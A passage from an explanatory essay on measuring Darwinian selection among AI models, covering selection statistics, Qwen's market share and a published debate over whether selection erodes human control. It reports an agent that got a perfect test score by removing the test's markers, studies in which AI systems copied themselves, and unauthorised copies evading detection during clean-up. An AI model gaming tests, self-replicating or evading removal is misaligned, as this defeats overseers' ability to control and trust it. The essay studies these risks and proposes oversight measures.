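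Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for separating the two in 1983. Measure each trait in standard deviations, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the selection terms for two traits with correlation $r$. The direct effect of trait 1 on relative fitness is then

$$\beta_1 = \frac{S_1 - r S_2}{1 - r^2}$$

Suppose the selection term is −0.5 for token use and −0.4 for accuracy, and the two traits have a correlation of 0.8. The direct effect for token use is (−0.5 + 0.32) / 0.36 = −0.5. The direct effect for accuracy is (−0.4 + 0.4) / 0.36 = 0, so all the selection against accuracy came through its correlation with token use.

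The method works only for traits that somebody has measured. If an analyst of the real market recorded accuracy and price but not speed, a fast model's success might appear to be a direct effect of its low price. When two traits are almost perfectly correlated, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the data produce large errors in the answer.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that customers of commercial models usually pay for tokens too. They expect token charges to reduce accuracy less where somebody checks the work. Their experiment doesn't test this, because neither market combined a token charge with a fine for errors.

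### What the surviving lineages add

Chance is a poor explanation for why eight of the ten token-market runs were down to a single surviving lineage within 25 rounds. In the neutral condition, which had almost identical turnover, no run ended with a single lineage, and an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived.

For the accuracy market, the comparison needs an adjustment, because it had fewer replacements. If $n$ random replacements occur one at a time in a population of $N$ agents, the number of founders with surviving descendants, $k$, roughly satisfies

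$$1 - \frac{1}{k} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)e^{-n/N^2}$$

This gives about 6 founders for the 50 replacements in the neutral condition, close to the 6.7 observed. It gives about 11 for the accuracy market's 18 or 19 replacements, but only 5.1 survived. Selection therefore seems to have removed about half the founders that chance would have left. Comparing 5.1 directly with 6.7 makes the effect look much smaller.

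These results come from one language model, one kind of task and a tiny population. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The same model both ran the agents and rewrote their prompts, so another model might have a different bias. The agents couldn't trade, communicate or set prices. Only the top five agents could be parents, which made selection stronger than bankruptcy alone would have. The experiment shows that a simple market can produce a trait nobody asked for, but it doesn't estimate how often real markets do.

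### Neutral copying as a baseline

A mathematical model of random copying can provide a similar baseline for the real AI market, which nobody can rerun without selection. Suppose two equally good AI models have one user each, and every new user copies the choice of a random existing user. Whichever model gets more users early on is then more likely to be copied. In the long run, each model's share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, so there is a one in five chance that one of them ends up with over 90% of users.

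Random copying produces a few very common variants and many rare ones if new variants appear from time to time. Researchers have found patterns like this in the popularity of baby names and dog breeds. On the Hub, a few parent models similarly have most of the fine-tunes. That alone doesn't show whether those parents were better or just lucky, because selection and random copying can both produce totals this uneven.

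Changes in share over time give a better test. Under random copying, a model's expected share next month equals its share this month, whatever its traits. An analyst can therefore group models by current share and age, and check whether those with a given trait grow faster than the others in their group. Age matters because new models attract attention just for being new.

The size of the chance effect depends on the number of independent choices, which effective population size measures. Suppose a model has 10% of the market, and next month developers start 1,000 new projects. If each project chooses separately, we would expect about 100 to use the model, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so a count of 150 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If the 1,000 projects belong to 20 companies that each make one choice for 50 projects, the standard deviation rises to 67, and a count of 150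 could easily arise by chance.

A trait that passes this test may still not have caused the growth, because the models that have it may also be cheaper or come from a company with a larger sales force.

### Changes in price, defaults and distribution

When a company changes one thing about a model without changing its weights, analysts can estimate the effect by comparing the model's growth with that of a similar model the change didn't affect. In the GPT-5.6 sale described earlier, daily tokens rose to 5.6 times their previous level for the discounted Terra and to 1.1 times for the full-price Sol. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that the discount multiplied Terra's use by about five.

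The division assumes that Terra and Sol would have grown equally without the sale. One can check whether they were growing equally in the weeks before, but companies often cut a model's price because its growth has started to slow. Customers who switch from the comparison model to the discounted one also inflate the ratio. If both models start with 1,000 units of traffic and 100 units move to the discounted one, the ratio becomes 1,100 to 900, or 1.22, although the discounted model gained only 10%.

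Changes of default can reveal more about the model itself, because they give people a model they didn't choose. Suppose a coding tool gives new users model A in odd weeks and model B in even weeks, and lets everyone switch. Three months later, 40% of those who started on A still use it, compared with 55% of those who started on B. The default can't explain that gap, because each model was the default for its own group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, users were more willing to stay with B than with A.

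Changes in distribution work the same way. If a cloud provider adds a model in some countries several months before others, usage in the later countries shows roughly what would have happened in the earlier ones without the launch. The comparison will be biased if the provider picks the most enthusiastic countries first, so an analyst should check pre-launch usage in those countries.

### Breeders and ecosystems

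Even if all these tests indicate selection, they don't show who or what did the selecting. A positive covariance between obedience and offspring can arise because a laboratory builds only on its most obedient models or because obedient copies last longer in their environment. The Price equation gives the same number for both. Human design can also affect transmission, when developers alter the offspring, and it can introduce models from outside the population.

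A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) centred on this question. In April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI", systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

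Their evidence for the danger of ecosystems comes mainly from biology and older digital experiments. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray built over 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites appeared that used other programs' copying code, followed by resistant hosts and then parasites of the parasites, though nobody had specified any of this as a goal.

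In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that the selection of AI systems is mostly closer to breeding than to natural selection. They are answering Hendrycks, who holds that Lewontin's conditions establish that natural selection will act on AI and that only the degree is in question. They reply that dog breeding meets those conditions as well as the evolution of wolves does, and that predicting behaviour depends on knowing who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs gentle by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, and companies similarly decide which AI systems to develop and release.

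In their view, competition between companies doesn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. They don't assume that domesticated AI systems are safe, since an army could breed them to kill. They also accept that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision, or "went feral", could evolve selfishness and pose a grave danger.

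The aviation example depends on people noticing crashes. Customers' preferences are a much weaker safeguard when customers can't easily tell a bad answer from a good one. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, for example, was a breeder scenario because the experimenters wrote every rule, yet it still produced agents that were nearly useless at arithmetic. This result fits Boudry and Friederich's warning that domestication isn't safety, but it weakens the expectation that breeders will get the traits they want.

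### The objections and replies

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, but a more intelligent AI system might be. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, sets out the argument that breeding for cognitive ability therefore erodes control. The argument requires the traits to be correlated, so that more capable models also tend to be less controllable, much as more accurate agents used more tokens.

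In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long version of his letter to PNAS, Boudry answers that chess computers became vastly stronger over several decades without becoming harder to control. They are a fair counterexample to the rule that AI always gets harder to control as it gets stronger. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about agents that can write software and use the internet.

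The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that when so many people select models for so many purposes, the process resembles ecology more than husbandry. A company may select for docility, and a platform may later select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry compares this to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops with no central plan. He argues that a model somebody breeds to hold users' attention may do harm, but a human still chose that trait. He also notes that diverse breeders are less likely to push every lineage in the same direction.

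It can be hard to say whether humans control selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents described earlier, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that humans set its benchmarks. Humans did choose this selection criterion, but the system then picked each parent and admitted each child automatically, without human approval.

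In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, added that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which they call "phenotypic" evaluation, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders judged animals and plants by their visible traits for thousands of years. They did, but he and Friederich also mention that potato breeders often ended up with poisonous varieties.

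Müller and colleagues also cite two studies in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Yet according to The Brighter Side of News, they held in their April paper that no known agent was capable of *full* self-replication. Evolution also requires the copies to vary, pass on their differences and keep themselves running, and neither side cites a population that does all of this outside a test environment.

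They appeal to the precautionary principle, that we shouldn't wait for certainty before preventing irreversible harm. This principle is about how to act under uncertainty, so it can't be used to determine how AI is evolving. Boudry objects that it leaves out the benefits lost by forgoing a technology, though he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Measurements that would divide them

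Much of this disagreement could become a disagreement about measurable quantities. The most useful ones to measure would be the two terms of the Price equation, with controllability as the trait. Researchers could score controllability by how reliably a model accepts correction or shuts down on request.

Suppose a company picks the parents of its next models for their capability, and those parents score two points below average on controllability. The selection term is −2. If safety training then raises each new model's score by three points, the transmission term is +3 and controllability improves by one point per generation. Selection would be eroding control, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue, even while models became better behaved, as Boudry argues. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as evidence that domestication works, but those scores measure only the total change.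 If people who modify open-weight models selected them in the same way but did no safety training, controllability would fall by two points per generation.

If the selection term were zero or positive across many model families, the argument from cognitive ability would be much weaker. A consistently negative term would mean that domestication depends on continual correction by developers.

One can also measure the share of new copies and derivatives that no human approved and, separately, the share whose selection criterion no human set. Boudry and Friederich would expect both shares to stay near zero outside experiments, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would expect them to rise as agents gain the ability to deploy themselves. For unapproved copies, one would also need the reproduction number, since a group whose copies leave an average of 0.2 successors each will soon disappear.

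Attempts to remove unauthorised copies would also provide a test. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that any imperfect control selects for escape. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unauthorised copies are good at evading detection, and a clean-up removes 20% of those and 95% of the others. That leaves 80 evaders and 45 others, so the evaders' share rises from 10% to 64%. Boudry accepts this danger and expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Whether the clean-up changes later generations depends on whether the survivors' descendants inherit what helped them survive. If the 80 survived because their machines happened to be switched off, their descendants would be no better at hiding. Investigators would have to test those descendants against copies from before the clean-up.

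Hardly anyone has the records for such measurements. In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it. They propose assessing whether a system can create new instances by itself, keep heritable changes, generate variation and act on its environment through tools such as browsers or cloud accounts, and whether it faces selection pressure. By these criteria, Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had heredity, variation and selection, but they couldn't start copies of themselves or do anything except submit an answer.

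Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges. Combined with offspring counts and behavioural tests of each version, these records would supply all the data the Price equation needs. Of the six thresholds they propose, one bans unsupervised self-deployment and another bans agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves. The other four require signed and revocable agent variants, sandboxed execution, independent logging of high-risk tool calls, and shutdown tests specified in advance. None of the six specifies how much heritable variation or how strong a selection pressure should trigger extra controls. A numerical threshold could, for example, require a review when unapproved copies leave more than 0.5 successors each on average, well before the population can sustain itself.

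## Estimating how strong selection is and how long it takes

Selection can be real but too weak to matter. Given enough data, a test for selection would detect a 1% advantage as well as a twofold one. But if a generation lasts a year, a type with a 1% advantage would need more than four centuries to grow from 1% of the population to half, while a type with a twofold advantage would need less than seven years. An analyst therefore has to estimate how fast selection is changing a population, and whether chance is changing it faster.

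### The selection coefficient

A type's odds are its share divided by the combined share of all its rivals. If the type is 1.28 times as fit as its rivals, its odds multiply by 1.28 every generation. The selection coefficient $s$ is the logarithm of that factor, so it equals the change in log odds per generation. For a share that goes from $p_0$ to $p_t$ in $t$ generations,

$$s = \frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

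Suppose a model's share rises from 20% to 40% in four generations. Its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.667, a factor of 2.67, and the natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98. Dividing that by four generations gives a selection coefficient of 0.245, which means the odds grow by about 28% each generation.

Odds are a better measure of selection here than percentage points because the same advantage moves a share by different amounts depending on where it starts. With a 28% advantage, a share of 1% rises to about 1.3% in one generation, and a share of 50% rises to 56%. The second change is more than 20 times as large in percentage points.

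Biologists use the term "selection coefficient" for different numbers, so published values need to be read with care. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* defines it as a rate, as above. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution*, a study of two bacterial strains competing inside fly cells, uses the term for the factor itself, which would be 1.28 in our example. A good way to estimate the strength of selection, used in the *Wolbachia* study, is to plot the log odds against time and fit a straight line through all the measurements. If the points bend away from the line, the advantage has changed.

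When two types grow exponentially and don't affect each other, $s$ is the difference between their growth rates. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses this to predict how two lines of cancer cells will compete. A similar prediction could work for AI. Suppose model A's usage grows by 12% a month on a service that doesn't offer model B, and B's grows by 5% on a service that doesn't offer A. The predicted coefficient is 0.065 a month. If the measured coefficient is 0.15 on a service that offers both, A is probably taking customers from B.

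Measuring a type's advantage after picking it because it won exaggerates selection. In the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, where there was no selection, the largest lineage began as one of 20 founders and ended with an average of 32% of the population. Chance alone therefore produced an apparent selection coefficient of roughly 0.9 per replacement of the population. The analyst should choose which types to follow before looking at the final shares.

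### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Lambert and Brand report that Alibaba's Qwen family made up 1% of new derivatives of leading open language models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. They put its share at 40% or more from May 2025 onwards, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for that month.

| Period | Change in log odds | $s$ per month | $s$ per three months | Advantage over three months |
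|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to May 2025 | 4.19 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 2.2 times |
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 1.5 times |
| Whole period | 5.40 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.9 times |

Qwen's share rose by 39 percentage points in the first period and 29 in the second, but the selection coefficient fell by half. The first period's coefficient is less certain, because a starting share reported as 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. That rounding alone allows a coefficient between 0.24 and 0.31 a month.

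The result also depends on which rivals Qwen is compared with. Llama's share was about 10% in May 2025 and 11% in February 2026, so Qwen's share grew only from about four times Llama's to about six times. The coefficient against Llama alone is 0.05 a month, less than half of the 0.13 against all rivals together. Most of the share Qwen gained in those months came from developers other than Meta.

None of these figures shows that Qwen's weights are better. Price may explain part of the rise, because Qwen offers many small models, which cost less to fine-tune. Another part may be due to distribution, since Alibaba kept releasing new versions while Meta and Google released few, and some training software may use Qwen by default. Any of these factors could change while the existing models stay the same.

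Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its declared parent is one of about 1,500 mainline models, such as an original Qwen release. So, unlike in biological growth, February's derivatives are not the offspring of January's. The coefficient measures how quickly developers changed their choice of starting model, and extrapolating as if Qwen's derivatives were themselves multiplying would be risky.

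### How long a takeover takes

If a type's advantage $s$ stays constant, the time it needs to reach a given share is the required change in its log odds divided by $s$. Going from 1% to half the population multiplies the odds by 99, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about $4.6/s$.

| Advantage per generation | $s$ | Generations from 1% to 50% | With three-month generations | With one-year generations |
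|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 462 | 115 years | 462 years |
| 10% | 0.095 | 48 | 12 years | 48 years |
| 28% | 0.245 | 19 | 4.7 years | 19 years |
| Twofold | 0.693 | 6.6 | 1.7 years | 6.6 years |
| Tenfold | 2.303 | 2.0 | 6 months | 2 years |

A type that starts at one in 10,000 takes only about twice as long to reach half the population as one that starts at one in 100, even though its starting share is 100 times smaller. Going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%.

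These times assume that the type survives while it is rare. The line founded by a single new individual with a 10% advantage has about an 80% chance of dying out, by Haldane's approximation. A company that launches a model on thousands of machines at once avoids most of this risk, but one person's new system prompt does not.

Over a few generations, selection can change a population noticeably only if the favoured type is already fairly common or its advantage is very large. In four generations, a 10% advantage raises a type's share from 1% to 1.5%, or from 20% to 27%. A twofold advantage raises it from 1% to 14%, or from 20% to 80%.

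### The opportunity for selection

The selection coefficient describes one type against its rivals. Many traits, such as accuracy or willingness to accept correction, vary by degree, and for these it is useful to know how far selection could move the average. The geneticist James Crow proposed a simple limit, which he called the opportunity for selection. It is the variance in offspring number divided by the square of the mean:

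$$I = \frac{\sigma^2}{\bar{w}^2}$$

*The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains that the opportunity for selection limits how far selection can change mean fitness and the standardised mean of any other trait. It applies to survival as well as reproduction. *Measuring maternal line selection driven by differential survival in ex situ collections* calculates it from how well different plant lines survive in conservation collections. If every line survives equally well, the opportunity for selection is zero.

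In the earlier example where 10 of 1,000 models left 100 offspring each and the rest left none, the variance was 99 and the mean was 1, so $I$ is 99. To see what that allows, measure a trait in standard deviations. The selection differential, $S$, is the trait's covariance with relative fitness, as *Selection Against Hybrids Maintains Genetic Divergence Between Populations* calculates it for the body length of fish. A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. The trait's standard deviation is now 1 and that of relative fitness is $\sqrt{I}$, so

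$$S = r\sqrt{I}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the trait and offspring number. The largest possible shift is $\sqrt{99}$, or 9.95 standard deviations, in one generation. This sounds absurd, but it can happen. If the ten successful models all have some feature that no other model has, and their offspring inherit it, the feature goes from 1% of the population to 100%. The standard deviation of a feature found in 1% of models is 0.0995, so a rise of 99 percentage points is 9.95 standard deviations.

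Most traits will correlate much more weakly with success. A correlation of 0.02 means that the trait accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in offspring number, which would be very difficult to detect. The trait's average still shifts by 0.02 × 9.95, or about 0.2 standard deviations, per generation, which is about two points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

Real offspring counts can be even more unequal. Laufer and colleagues' figures for fine-tunes on the Hugging Face Hub imply an opportunity for selection of about 12,000, if all 1.86 million models count as possible parents. But much of that variation comes from age, fame and luck, and the opportunity for selection is only an upper limit on how strong selection can be. A high value does not show that selection is acting on any particular trait.

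### The breeder's equation

Offspring may inherit only part of what made their parents unusual. The breeder's equation allows for this by multiplying the selection differential by the heritability, $h^2$, the fraction of the parents' difference from the average that reappears in their offspring:

$$R = h^2 S$$

If parents that score 10 points above average have offspring that score 5 points above average, the heritability is 0.5. A selection differential of 0.2 standard deviations then gives a response, $R$, of 0.1 standard deviations. Exact copies of a prompt have a heritability of nearly 1 on the same model and task, while a model that developers have heavily redesigned may have inherited very little. The equation leaves out transmission bias, so if developers also change every new version in the same direction, that shift has to be added separately.

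Breeders get much faster responses because they choose the parents. *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* defines the response as the intensity of selection times the standard deviation of the desired trait times the accuracy, which is the correlation between the breeder's score and that trait. Suppose a developer keeps the best 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes by benchmark score, and benchmark scores correlate at 0.5 with real usefulness. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the intensity is 2.67, so the chosen models are about 1.3 standard deviations more useful than average. If the developer kept the best 100, they would still be about 0.9 standard deviations more useful than average.

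More intense selection can bring quick gains, but it reduces the variation that later gains depend on, according to *Genomics and breeding innovations for enhancing genetic gain for climate resilience*. For example, a developer who builds every future model from the same ten fine-tunes will have fewer differences between models to select from.

### Selection against drift

The same unequal offspring numbers also increase drift. In a population with an effective size of $N_e$, chance typically moves a trait's average by $1/\sqrt{N_e}$ standard deviations per generation. The effective size in our example is 10, so drift is about 0.32, more than the 0.2 from selection. An analyst usually couldn't tell the direction of selection from a single generation.

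Over enough generations, selection moves the average more than drift does, because selection's steps all go in the same direction while drift's steps partly cancel. After $t$ generations, selection has moved the average by $0.2t$ and drift has typically moved it by $0.32\sqrt{t}$. The two are equal after about 2.5 generations. If the offspring inherit only half the difference, selection moves the average by $0.1t$ and takes about 10 generations to match drift.

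| | Difference fully inherited | Half inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from selection per generation | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generations until selection overtakes drift | 2.5 | 10 |
| With three-month generations | 7.5 months | 2.5 years |
| With one-year generations | 2.5 years | 10 years |

The estimate of 10 generations is conservative because it is based on the assumption that redesign adds as much random change as it removes. If redesign adds none, drift would act only on the inherited part of the trait and would be about 0.22 per generation. Selection would then overtake drift after about five generations.

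When the effects of selection and drift are equal in size, there is still about a one in six chance that drift has moved the average the wrong way. Waiting until selection's effect is twice as large as drift's reduces that chance to about 2%, but takes four times as long, 10 or 40 generations.

One might expect selection to overtake drift sooner when success is more unequal. It doesn't, because a larger variance in offspring number speeds up both by the same factor. If the trait is fully inherited, the number of generations required is approximately

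$$t = \frac{1}{r^2 N}$$

where $N$ is the number of models, provided each succeeds or fails independently. With a correlation of 0.02, this gives 25 generations for 100 models, 2.5 for 1,000, and less than one for 10,000. What helps selection to stand out from chance is a stronger link between the trait and success, or more independent models.

These calculations also assume that enough variation always remains for selection to act on. With an effective population size of 10, drift alone removes about a tenth of the inherited variation every generation, or 65% of it in ten generations. The shift of 0.2 will shrink unless fine-tuning, redesign or new developers replace the lost variation.

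### Lo and Zhao's waiting times

So far the advantage has been the same in every generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* considers lineages whose advantage varies because a shared failure occasionally strikes every copy. Suppose the better type starts with a fraction $z_0$ of its rival's numbers, and its expected log growth is higher by $d$. The average number of AI generations before it catches up is then at least

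$$\frac{\ln(1/z_0)}{d}$$

Selection can take a very long time to separate a good policy from a slightly better one, as the earlier example of copies that either serve people or only copy themselves shows. The best possible policy there was for half the copies to serve, which gave a lineage an expected log growth of 0.575, compared with 0.558 when all of them serve. If the better lineage starts with a tenth as many copies as the other, it needs at least 138 generations on average to catch up. Against a lineage in which 60% of copies serve, the difference in log growth is only 0.0009, and catching up from the same starting ratio takes at least about 2,460 generations on average.

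Luck also takes longer to average out than in the drift example. In a normal generation, the lineage in which half the copies serve grows about 6% relative to the lineage in which all of them serve, but a failure halves its relative size. Since failures happen in 5% of generations, the log ratio of the two sizes typically swings by 0.16 per generation, compared with an average gain of 0.017. The accumulated gain takes about 95 generations to match the typical accumulated swing.

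Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens after people stop controlling AI. They began with equal numbers of 101 types, ranging from one that never serves people to one that always does. For 40 AI generations, a penalty gave copies that didn't serve 30% fewer offspring, and people rewarded copies they believed had served. Then the penalty and rewards ended, and people did nothing but restore copies after failures. Lo and Zhao tried three combinations of failure risk, disadvantage from serving and accuracy in choosing which copies to restore, with 500 random sequences of failures.

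The median time for the population to come close to its long-run behaviour ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which is 150 to 550 years if a generation lasts three months, or 600 to 2,200 years if it lasts one year. During the first 50 generations after control ended, the average share of serving behaviour stayed at 87% or more in all three cases, although its long-run values were 48%, 38% and 20%. A population can therefore look well behaved for decades while selection slowly reduces serving behaviour.

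These times depend on the assumptions that no new types appear, AI systems cannot restore themselves, people's responses never change once control has ended, and each lineage is so large that only shared failures introduce chance. Lo and Zhao say that the parameters are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are not forecasts. The long waits result mainly from small differences in growth, so they are compatible with Qwen's rise in two years.

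### Inherited learning and deliberate search

Selection is not the only way a population can adapt, and for AI it may be the slowest. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares selection alone (Darwinian evolution) with selection plus inherited learning (Lamarckian) and with a third mechanism that adds a search among variants (agent-directed). The simulations described earlier, in which one individual in 10,000 starts with the new best behaviour, gave these average times:

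| Lost growth still to recover | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 generations | 11 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

In the Darwinian population, most of the time passes while a rare type becomes common. The well-adapted lineage has a growth advantage of 0.081 per generation, so it needs roughly 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to a large share. If it started at one in 100, it would need about half as long. The model has no mutation, so the population would never adapt if no member had the new behaviour at the start.

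Learning avoids this wait because the badly adapted majority improves. In the simulations, each generation closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1% of its initial value when the gap falls to a tenth, which takes 22 generations. With search, a variant first closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and learning then closes 10% of what remains.

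Lamarckian evolution has the faster long-run rate only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. At 5%, learning would still recover 99% of the lost growth in about 45 generations, far sooner than selection could make the rare lineage common.

Most of this rapid adaptation comes from learning rather than selection. In the Price equation, improvement between parents and offspring belongs to the transmission term. As learning makes the lineages more alike, their growth rates converge and selection has less variation to act on. An analyst who attributed all of the AI models' adaptation over six generations to selection would greatly overestimate the selection coefficient.

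The model favours learning and search because it assumes that every attempt moves behaviour in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator that rewards the wrong target. Agents approach that target just as quickly as they would the right one, and extra variants only get them there sooner. The paper mentions an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

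Selection can eventually correct such a mistake because it depends on actual growth, not on what the evaluator rewards. But the correction is slowest when the evaluator is nearly right. If the best mix of two behaviours is 60:40 and the evaluator rewards 55:45, a lineage with the correct mix has a growth advantage of only 0.005. It would need about 1,800 generations to become common if it started at one in 10,000. Little growth is lost in the meantime, but the harm may be significant if the neglected behaviour is a safety precaution.

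### Few generations or many

Selection may matter even over short periods because fitness differences can be large and generations short. Qwen's growth corresponds to nearly a twofold advantage every three months, enough to go from a 1% share to half in under two years. Offspring numbers on the Hub are so unequal that even traits loosely connected with success could quickly become more or less common. Agent configurations can reproduce even faster, as the turnover in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shows. If a new generation of prompts appeared every day, a prompt with a 10% advantage would go from 1% to half of all prompts in 48 days.

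A large advantage matters much less if it doesn't last. Lambert and Brand's data on open models' token use at OpenRouter show several sharp reversals. Meta had 37% of tokens in January 2025 and none in the data by August (the data cover only each month's top ten open models). DeepSeek reached 76% in June 2025 but fell to 31% by the following January. One new model from Xiaomi went from zero to 27% within about a month. If a model's advantage is randomly either 0.3 or −0.3 in each generation, its log odds will typically move by 1.2 over 16 generations, whereas a constant advantage of 0.3 would move them by 4.8.

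Selection can steadily favour a trait that successive leaders share, even when no single lineage stays in front for long. While individual developers rose and fell, Chinese models as a group went from 3% of those tokens to 73% in 14 months, which gives a selection coefficient of 0.32 a month. Their country of origin is unlikely to be the cause itself, but a low price or a permissive licence could be.

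Redesign between versions is a more serious obstacle to selection on traits that depend on training. If a new version inherits only a tenth of what distinguished its parent, the shift of 0.2 standard deviations falls to 0.02, and selection would need about 250 generations to exceed drift of 0.32. Companies can also reverse a trend in one release. Selection on behaviour is therefore probably strongest where people copy a model or prompt nearly unchanged, and weakest where a developer retrains each version from scratch.

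Few generations have passed so far, too. Longpre and colleagues found that only 7% of Hugging Face downloads went to models produced by two or more rounds of derivation. Designs with yearly generations go through only about four in four years, and over that time a 10% advantage barely increases a rare type's share.

The small number of independent lineages makes such a short record even harder to interpret. The effective number of families among new open-weight derivatives was about 2 in February 2026. If families got their traits by chance, the population's average would typically differ from the average across families by $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.7 standard deviations. A trait that Qwen had by chance could therefore have become common in two years without contributing to Qwen's success.

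On this evidence, selection can plausibly change which model families and agent prompts are common within a year or two. It is much less likely to have had time to change how major developers' models behave through small differences in success. Faster agent generations could let these small differences have an effect sooner, but only if the same traits keep increasing success and enough separate lineages carry them.
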